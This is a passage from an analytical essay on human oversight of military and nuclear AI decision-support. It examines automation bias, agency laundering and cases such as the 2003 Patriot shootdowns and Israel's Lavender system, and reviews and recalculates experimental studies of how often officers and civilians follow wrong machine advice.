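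A defence minister who already wanted a strike could meet all five conditions by choosing the warning software known to give the highest threat scores and then calling its output objective. An analyst genuinely misled by the software's output would not meet them, because Rubel and colleagues think moral responsibility requires access to the relevant information. Agency laundering, in which a person shifts responsibility onto a machine, also differs from the laundering in the table above, where the head of intelligence lent credibility to a machine's claim. The same official could do both by signing the assessment and later blaming the software.

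*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, applies a similar idea to war. It compares military AI to a "moral car wash", because confidence scores and procedural checks can let leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence and that they are not personally responsible for it. If so, this weakens one of the main arguments for human control, that people take more care over decisions they must live with.

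In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee these systems and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people could not provide the required oversight. Second, the policies therefore made faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them, and allowed agencies and vendors to avoid accountability by pointing to the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

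For nuclear weapons, this means that a promise to leave the launch decision to people could make it easier to bring AI into everything before that decision. Encode reads the 2025 defence act as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation, which is the kind of arrangement Green has in mind. But he was writing about civilian government, and much of his evidence comes from settings such as courts, where officials handle many routine cases. Public review would also be hard to arrange for secret warning systems. And he doesn't show that nuclear-armed states would be more cautious if they had never made the promise.

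In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kahn (2025) agrees that relying on a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security". Her example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than even elite pilots do and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The pilot remains responsible without directly controlling the aircraft. Kahn is more hopeful than Green because militaries can test their systems thoroughly and train the people who use them. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) take a position between Kahn's and Green's, that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient.

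### Patriot crews in 2003

If Kahn is right about training, the Patriot shootdowns in the Iraq war show what happens when an army trains people to trust the system too much. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system wrongly reported a missile.

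Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the aircraft had not responded to the battery's electronic identification request. The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the display.

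Army investigators found unquestioning trust in the machine throughout the Patriot community, which suggests that the problem went beyond two careless crews. This was relay in a very short chain, in which the machine classified a track and people allowed the missile to launch. It was not laundering, because the crews knew that the classification came from a computer. Clearly labeling advice as a machine's therefore does not protect against unquestioning trust when an employer has taught people to believe the machine.

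Two shootdowns aren't enough to estimate how often crews pass on a machine's error. That would require knowing how many false tracks the crews saw and how often they held fire. The crews also believed that a missile was coming at them, which puts them closer to the position of a local commander than to that of a president with submarines safely at sea. Still, the Tornado case suggests that removing a crew's other sources of information can turn human approval into a formality, even when nobody intends it.

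### The dispute over Lavender

Israel used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using Lavender in this way and said it was a database for cross-checking intelligence, which analysts then had to examine.

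Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*, they attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted, that is, to Israel's rules of engagement. On this account, commanders had decided beforehand how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the operators did not surrender their judgment to a machine.

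The rubber-stamping and threshold accounts differ less than they seem to over whether officers pass on the machine's mistakes. Suppose commanders accept every name above a certain score, and 100 out of 1,000 such names are wrong. An officer who approves everything in seconds lets all 100 through. So does an officer who spends an hour confirming that each score is above the threshold, unless the officer also looks for evidence that the score left out. Giving reviewers more time would help if the problem was rubber-stamping, but commanders would have to raise the threshold if it was set too low.

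The accounts differ more over responsibility. A commander who knows the error rate and accepts it does not show automation bias, whether or not the choice is moral, because the commander relies on the system exactly as much as intended. If the same commander later blamed the software for the deaths, that would look very much like agency laundering, but admitting to having accepted the error rate would not. Both accounts may be partly true, since practice could have varied between units and over time.

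The same question about thresholds would arise in nuclear warning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked industry for "confidence-scored alerts", and someone will have to decide how high a score must be before an alert reaches a general. An official might make that decision long before a crisis, and a duty officer who correctly applied the threshold could still pass on an error.

### What AI changes about staff work

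Much of this may also happen without machines. Presidents have always depended on people who select, frame and shorten what they hear, and officials cut the caveats from the Iraq paper without software. If all staff work passes on someone's framing, a machine may only be taking over the first draft from a human analyst, and it may even write a better one. The fair comparison is then with that analyst, and critics would have to show that a false claim spreads further when it starts in a machine than when it starts with a person.

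Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts part of this objection. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not explain or even question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on.

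AI also increases the volume of work each person handles. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, matched the work of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work that could be cut without harm, but with a hundredth of the people, there is less chance that somebody will remember that a building is a school or that a maneuver is an annual exercise. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Outdated data was the likely cause, according to Keating, though Maven's role is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to re-check the underlying intelligence before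 making recommendations.

Another difference is that a junior analyst who is guessing often sounds unsure, while a language model can present a guess in the same polished prose as a well-supported finding. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, which are harder to spot than obvious failures. They also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make people less likely to stop the mistakes it still makes.

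Better software can still be safer overall, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system is wrong 10 percent of the time and people pass on 30 percent of its errors, while a new one is wrong 1 percent of the time and people pass on 90 percent of its errors. The share of all outputs that become uncaught errors falls from 3 percent to 0.9 percent. By the critics' own reasoning, the new system would be safer, though their point would still matter for nuclear weapons, where one uncaught error could be catastrophic.

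Hidden sources are harder to uncover when a model has blended many reports into one paragraph, though I don't think the problem is unique to AI. A general can call a human analyst and learn that a claim rests on one defector. Software can also list its sources, and could be built to keep caveats attached, which human editors often fail to do. But somebody still has to open the sources and read them, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

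The clearest difference is that one error can mislead many analysts at once. Suppose that analysts in three agencies each have a one-in-ten chance of misreading the missile brigade's exercise. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong only one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same model, which misreads the exercise one time in ten, they may all be wrong one time in ten, and the president hears three agencies agree. Human agencies have shared mistakes too, and a single false report can spread by ordinary circulation, as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes in the case of the Chinese ship. But people in separate agencies usually have to read each other's work or talk before they share a mistake, whereas a common model can lead them all to the same mistake before they have any contact.

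## How often military and security personnel follow wrong machine advice

Critics and defenders of human review disagree about what a person does with a piece of wrong advice. Researchers have begun to measure how often people follow such advice, though with pictures of aircraft and simulated strikes instead of nuclear warnings. In the most direct test so far, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed an AI system's wrong advice about 8 percent of the time, and similar civilians did so about 18 percent of the time. Both figures depend a good deal on the counting method.

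### The public baseline

The civilian figures come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

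After a participant gave a first answer, a "team member" usually suggested an identification. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

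People changed their answer in 23 percent of the advised rounds. Advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, however skilled the person is. If people changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in nearly half of those rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to follow a curve depending on how much they already knew about it. People who know nothing about a technology tend to distrust it. Those who know a little often overrate their own understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and those who know a lot should rely on it about the right amount. To test this, the researchers scored each participant's background in AI. Familiarity and practical experience each made up 40% of the score, and a two-question quiz made up the rest. Only 25 people answered both questions correctly.

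The results roughly followed the expected pattern. With other characteristics held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent further up the scale, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest scores. In the raw data, adults with close to average scores were the most likely to change their answer.

But this curve shows how readily people switched answers on AI advice, and it counts a switch from right to wrong the same as a switch from wrong to right. The fall to 16 percent among the best informed could therefore mean that they resisted bad advice, or that they had become too stubborn to take good advice. Another result favours the first reading. Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one, among people who had done badly in practice. Corrections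 made up about half of these switches among people with little AI background and nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

The bigger problem with the baseline is that most people could hardly do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when chance would give 50. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to trust an adviser who has supposedly trained for the job, but an officer who has watched the same warning display for years has less reason to.

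Horowitz and Kahn defended their choice of participants by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The West Point experiment gives some reason to think they might.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets through a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took the same test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers right, against 52 percent for the comparison group.

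The researchers measured how often people followed wrong advice using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They counted a case of automation bias when the AI wrongly contradicted a participant's first answer and the participant switched to match it. The paper gives two sets of results, which look inconsistent because they are percentages of different totals.

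| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong, if half were | about 258 | about 796 |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice rounds | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| The researchers' adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower pair, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, includes rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The higher pair, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, comes from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice, so it better measures how often people follow it. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, don't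 overlap.

Even the higher pair of figures understates how often the AI swayed people who had started out right, because it includes people whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore couldn't switch to the wrong answer. If first answers were right as often in these rounds as in the practice rounds, cadets abandoned 20 of the roughly 199 correct answers that the AI wrongly contradicted, or 10 percent, and the public abandoned 143 of about 414, or 35 percent. These figures are rough because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not.

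The study did not count people as following the AI if they were wrong from the start and kept their answer when the AI confirmed it. In a crisis, this may be more dangerous than switching to a wrong answer, because an officer who already suspects an attack and then sees a false alert does not need to change their mind.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably helped the cadets do better, but they say their experiment can't establish the cause. In their model, neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' advantage wasn't simply a matter of knowing more about AI. This result doesn't refute the curve in the earlier survey, because the model tested for a straight-line relationship and would have missed one that rises and then falls.

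The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to them. The public switched at nearly the same rate for both levels of testing, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These figures cover right and wrong advice together.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies. The response was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. One sentence about testing made the cadets almost twice as willing to change their answers. Software installed in a nuclear warning centre would presumably have a good test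 record too, but nobody could have tested it on a real nuclear attack.

### Did people really reject good advice 45 percent of the time?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' easier AI-advised rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. By these figures, cadets rejected good advice 11 times as often as they accepted bad advice. That would make too much distrust a far bigger problem than too much trust, and a president's advisers would be more likely to dismiss a true warning than to believe a false one.

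The counts suggest that the 229 rounds behind the 44.4 percent were not all real rejections of correct advice. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times, so 229 rejections would mean the cadets rejected 89 percent of it. Because correct advice can only contradict someone whose first answer was wrong, the cadets would also have to have started out wrong in at least 229 of those 258 rounds. That is hard to believe, especially for the easier rounds, because the cadets had been right 77 percent of the time in practice.

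The likely cause is the study's definition of following advice, which requires the participant to switch answers. A cadet who correctly identifies a friendly aircraft, hears the AI agree and keeps the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

If so, it is possible to estimate how many of the 229 were real rejections. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, and assume that nobody abandoned a right answer after the AI had agreed with it. Then

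real rejections ≈ 229 − 258 × *a*

If the cadets did as well as they had during practice, *a* is 0.77 and there were about 30 real rejections, or 6 percent of the 516 rounds. If the time limit and the partly hidden aircraft lowered *a* to 0.65, there were about 61 real rejections, or 12 percent. Both rates are far below 44.4 percent.

Cadets and civilians could also differ despite their nearly identical percentages. With *a* at 0.77, the AI correctly contradicted cadets about 59 times, and they accepted roughly half of these corrections. By the same calculation, with *a* at 0.52, civilians accepted only about a fifth. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them any readier to take good advice. That conclusion may not hold if the count excludes rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed.

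If the cadets really accepted about half of the good corrections and a tenth of the bad ones, they were checking the advice against the picture, and this would be the best experimental evidence yet for those who defend human judgment. I would be cautious about this result, because the same calculation implies that the public accepted bad advice more often than good. That is odd enough to suggest that practice scores are a poor guide to the test rounds. Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

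### From an aircraft picture to a nuclear warning

The cadets' 8 percent and the public's 18 percent are the closest measures of transmission in these experiments, but they lack a baseline. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so nobody knows how often people would have changed their minds if they had simply been asked again.

Participants may quite often change their answers for reasons other than the advice. Kahn and colleagues' summary statistics show cadets changing their answer in 14 percent of advised rounds and the public in 23 percent, but their text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent without explaining the difference. If the lower figures count only switches towards the advice, then about half of all switches went against it, and some of the AI's apparent influence is just indecision. The true transmission of the AI's influence in this task would then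 be lower than 0.08 for cadets and 0.18 for the public.

The study's design probably also lowered the figures by having participants commit to an answer before they saw any advice and reminding them of that answer afterwards. Officers looking at a fused warning display would often see the machine's assessment first, and may never form a view of their own. The anchoring described in the previous section would then have a stronger effect.

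The cadets' mistakes also had no real consequences, and they received only a small amount of course credit for taking part. Higher stakes might make them more careful or more inclined to defer. The researchers also combined two kinds of wrong advice, calling a friend an enemy and calling an enemy a friend. Only the first resembles a false alarm, and people might resist it more or less strongly than the second.

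The cadets were students in their early twenties, with none of the experience of the officers who staff a warning centre. They were all at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the comparison group. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about new technology. That is fair about the task, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025.

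The experiment could not detect omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also tested only how advice passes through one person. No cadet wrote up the identification for a superior who then had to decide whether to believe it, so the results can't show whether a second reader would catch errors the first one missed, or whether laundering occurs.

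### Australian trainees and Israeli soldiers

Unlike the aircraft studies, an Australian experiment also measured decisions made without advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe sessions in 2024 with 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed it only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

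Some clips had on-screen labels like those of object-recognition software, some right and some wrong, and other clips had no labels. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly. Taken at face value, this result means the labels had almost no influence on the trainees' choices.

The trainees also made many mistakes that the software didn't cause. In one set of clips, they often shot a stranger who was holding a camera, and they were far less likely to choose correctly than when he held a rifle. Correct labels didn't measurably reduce these errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trainees spotted the bad labels. They may have ignored all the labels, which would also produce a transmission of zero.

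Dobos and colleagues suggest one reason for this is that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them altogether. The trainees could also see the stranger, and people tend to trust their own eyes, but an officer in a bunker would have no direct view of a missile.

The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For a trainee who would otherwise choose correctly 70 percent of the time, even the most precise estimate for correct labels is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 61 to 78 percent, assuming the researchers used a standard logit model.

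A much larger study of Israeli military personnel included two experiments with 2,015 people and a close replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting, according to its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against making too much of a single study.

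The Israeli result is evidence against critics who expect soldiers to approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with the cadets' 8 percent. The soldiers preferred recommendations from humans to those from an AI, which doesn't mean they were good at catching the AI's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers approved 80 percent of wrong recommendations from human analysts and 70 percent of wrong ones from the AI. They would be less willing to accept the AI's advice than the analysts', but would still approve most of its wrong recommendations.

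### What officers and officials say

Most of the evidence about officers and officials consists of their opinions of AI, because senior people are easier to survey than to test. These opinions may not predict how they would respond to wrong advice. In the West Point study, cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the researchers' model, a person's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

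An overall trust score can hide selective caution, and some of the cadets' individual answers fit their behaviour better. Cadets were more likely than the public to see useful applications for AI, but they were also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, more people agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

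Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied the most senior military group in this research. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people who may become generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people a series of imaginary products with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature affects their ratings. The officers read about a large war against a peer adversary in which the Army adopts a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the civilian deaths that resulted and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology from one to five.

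They trusted AI more when it was precise, when a human kept some control over it and when it was subject to international regulation. They also preferred non-lethal uses. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their trust ratings averaged 0.68 for AI that collected intelligence, about 0.07 higher than for AI used in strikes. Lushenko thinks his results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines.

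The ratings show that officers distinguish between systems when someone explains the differences. But no officer in the study received a recommendation or had to act on one. The technologies they rated ran on ground, air or space platforms and had effects such as civilian casualties. It is therefore uncertain how well the ratings apply to software that briefs a commander, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions.

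The officers' preference for AI in intelligence work is the most relevant result for nuclear decisions, because intelligence is how AI would most easily influence a president. Officers may check a machine that only provides information less carefully than one that fires weapons. Lushenko's experiment can't confirm this, because it measured how much officers said they trusted a system, not how carefully they checked it. The result is still a reason to test officers with intelligence reports as well as with targets.

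A more recent survey also covers civilian officials. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87 percent had served in government. The team recruited them through professional networks, and 111 of 350 invitations led to a completed survey. According to the report, people who already worry about AI may therefore be overrepresented.

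Of the practitioners surveyed, 96 percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not control NC3 systems autonomously. Their biggest military worry, which 62 percent put among their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle. Some also raised "overreliance and automation bias" in their own words. Practitioners are therefore aware of the danger that critics describe, but the survey does not show whether this awareness protects them, because it did not give them any bad advice to reject.

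Sixty-one percent of respondents saw intelligence analysis and threat assessment as one of the best opportunities for military AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57 percent of them want a human to make the nuclear decision and also see great promise in having AI help prepare the intelligence behind it.

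## Whether high stakes and short deadlines make people more or less cautious

The West Point cadets who accepted an AI's advice about an aircraft could earn a little course credit and risked nothing. A president told that missiles are coming would have minutes to respond, with the country's survival at stake. High stakes might make people think harder and trust computers less, as defenders of human judgment expect. But a short deadline leaves less time for checking, and people have less reason to check a system that has been right for years. The cadets' 8 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real alarm.

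### Stakes and deadlines

Some evidence suggests that people are less willing to use algorithms when more is at stake. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, offered 143 students at a German university a choice between an algorithm that would succeed 70 percent of the time and a human expert who would succeed 60 percent of the time. The students won €4 if their choice succeeded, so the algorithm was the better choice in every scenario. Still, 49 percent chose the human when the scenario involved driving, medical scans or criminal cases, compared with 29 percent when it involved dating, recipes or weather forecasts.

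A commander with the same habit would dismiss some true alarms as well as false ones. The students had the same €4 at stake whichever story they read, so the experiment shows the effect of a grave story more than the effect of real danger. Filiz and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether serious consequences make people more averse to algorithms.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, varied the bonus as well as the story participants read, and found the opposite. Fifty-two people recruited online learned to diagnose an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with AI recommendations, 28 of which were right. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which would shrink if they got fewer than 90 percent right.

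The high-stakes group spent longer on the AI-supported diagnoses but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, the median participant kept that answer 33 percent of the time in the high-stakes group and 42 percent in the low-stakes group, though this particular difference was not quite statistically significant. Always following the AI would have given 70 percent accuracy, too low to earn any of the larger bonus. Participants should have known this from the practice rounds, in which the AI was right 14 times out of 20.

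Johnson writes that people facing high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. His statistical model supports a weaker conclusion. With low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that someone would stick with a correct answer. With high stakes, the model multiplies that effect by 0.32, which cancels it out (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1), so extra time neither helped nor hurt. This still counts against the idea that fear of a mistake makes people better at spotting one.

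The two experiments may not conflict. The German students could turn to a human expert, while Johnson's participants had only their own uncertain judgment to weigh against the AI's advice. A duty officer alone with a screen is in the same position as Johnson's participants. A president could ask a general, though that helps only if the general knows something that did not come from the AI.

A nuclear decision also has a deadline. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that people want leaders to deliberate carefully about nuclear war, but that time pressure tends to make anyone favour feelings over facts. It is less clear whether time pressure also makes people favour a machine's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of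 tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with AI estimates shown to them. In both sessions, they had a time limit for half of the images.

Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7 percent, and the time limit did not make this more frequent. But it did make the experts rely on the AI more, and their errors grew larger. A common measure of this kind of reliance is

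weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. This is the *w* that the missile-brigade example set at 0.5. Using a related model, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when time was short. They also cite research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average, so 0.5 is somewhat high but realistic.

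More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which favours the defenders. In other research on deadlines, one experiment found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less. The pathologists' result suggests that someone could misjudge a nuclear warning by letting the machine move an estimate slightly too far. The difference between a tumour percentage of 30 and 35 hardly matters, but a similar shift could matter a lot if a leader has in mind some level of risk above which to strike.

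### A long record of being right

People also learn how much to trust a system from how it has behaved, and a good record can make its rare failures harder to catch. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation that sometimes failed. They found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies, a finding Kahn and colleagues cite.

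In an early experiment behind the idea, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that it missed. Because the experiment compared steady with changing reliability, predictability may have dulled people's attention as much as accuracy did.

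The effect also disappeared when people had nothing to do but watch for malfunctions. But Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer was complicated. Officers in a warning centre may therefore be prone to it even if they have only one job, because deciding whether an alert built from radar, satellite images and intelligence reports is genuine looks more like diagnosis than like watching a gauge. Lyell and Coiera also caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

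People may quickly come to trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong.

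These drops include both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so they overstate transmission. Every reader also saw the ten correct suggestions first, and nobody knows how much that short record contributed. But the readers were specialists doing their own job, and they did much worse with wrong advice than one would expect from the cadets' 8 percent.

American warning crews have historically held thousands of routine conferences about odd data, which gave them plenty of reminders that their system can be wrong. A president has no such experience, because officers dismiss nearly every alarm before it reaches the president. Software that removes false tracks would save the crews a lot of wasted effort, but it would also make their experience more like the president's. Some of them might never have seen a false alarm until a serious one got through.

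### A simulated Petrov

For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga put 113 people in a simulated nuclear crisis that combined several of these pressures. An AI adviser's assessment eventually contradicted warning data that the participants could read for themselves.

Each participant went through five crises between the United States and North Korea and had one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 early-warning indicators, such as whether enemy communications had suddenly gone quiet. Then they estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI output put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Burga had written this output himself, though participants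 believed it came from a language model trained on military data.

A control group saw only the indicators. A second group had an AI adviser that had been roughly right in all four earlier crises. The third group's adviser had made one glaring mistake, when it gave a very high risk estimate for a plainly low-risk situation.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | (baseline) |
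| AI adviser with a clean record | 31.4% | 0.23 |
| AI adviser that had failed once | 9.1% | about 0 |

Unlike the aircraft studies, Burga's study has the baseline needed to calculate transmission, and its participants decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. Wrong advice from a machine with a clean record more than tripled the number of people who launched, but a single earlier failure removed the effect. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier research that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. Burga's result suggests that experiencing a failure may reduce the bias more than hearing about one. It also fits the case of Petrov, whom the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as "rightly skeptical of a system he knew to be new and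 untested".

The percentages are consistent with 3 launches among 34 people with no advice, 11 among 35 with the clean-record adviser, and 4 among 44 with the adviser that had failed. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.23 estimate is roughly 0.05 to 0.41, so the bias is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Burga points out that no group received the same advice from a human, so people may simply have followed advice that had worked before. Sixty-eight percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had a military affiliation. Nearly one in eleven people without AI advice started a nuclear war over fairly calm data, so some participants probably did not take the task as seriously as a real officer would.

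The AI's estimate of 67 percent may also have mattered. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61 percent. Anyone who adopted the AI's number would have been just above that point. An estimate of 55 percent might have worried people almost as much but led to far fewer strikes.

Simple distrust of the AI could also explain the third group's restraint. In the fifth crisis, the AI assessment contradicted the readable data for everyone who had an adviser, so that crisis cannot show whether people who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored a correct warning.

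Burga thinks automation bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis than in his simulation. Leaders might be more vigilant when the danger is real, and he cites research suggesting that they are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under much more stress, and a real system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time. Its users might also have years of good experience with it, while his participants had only four rounds.

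### AI as the enemy's weapon and as an adviser

Christopher Whyte, who studied human presence in the loop in 2023, has also run crisis simulations with people whose jobs are closer to real crisis decision-making. In one, the AI belonged to the adversary. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers assisted by AI, and others learned that an AI program was directing the whole operation.

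Professionals who faced the AI-directed operation doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Those in the other two groups mostly followed their training. Education and experience made a difference against AI-assisted hackers but not against the AI-directed operation.

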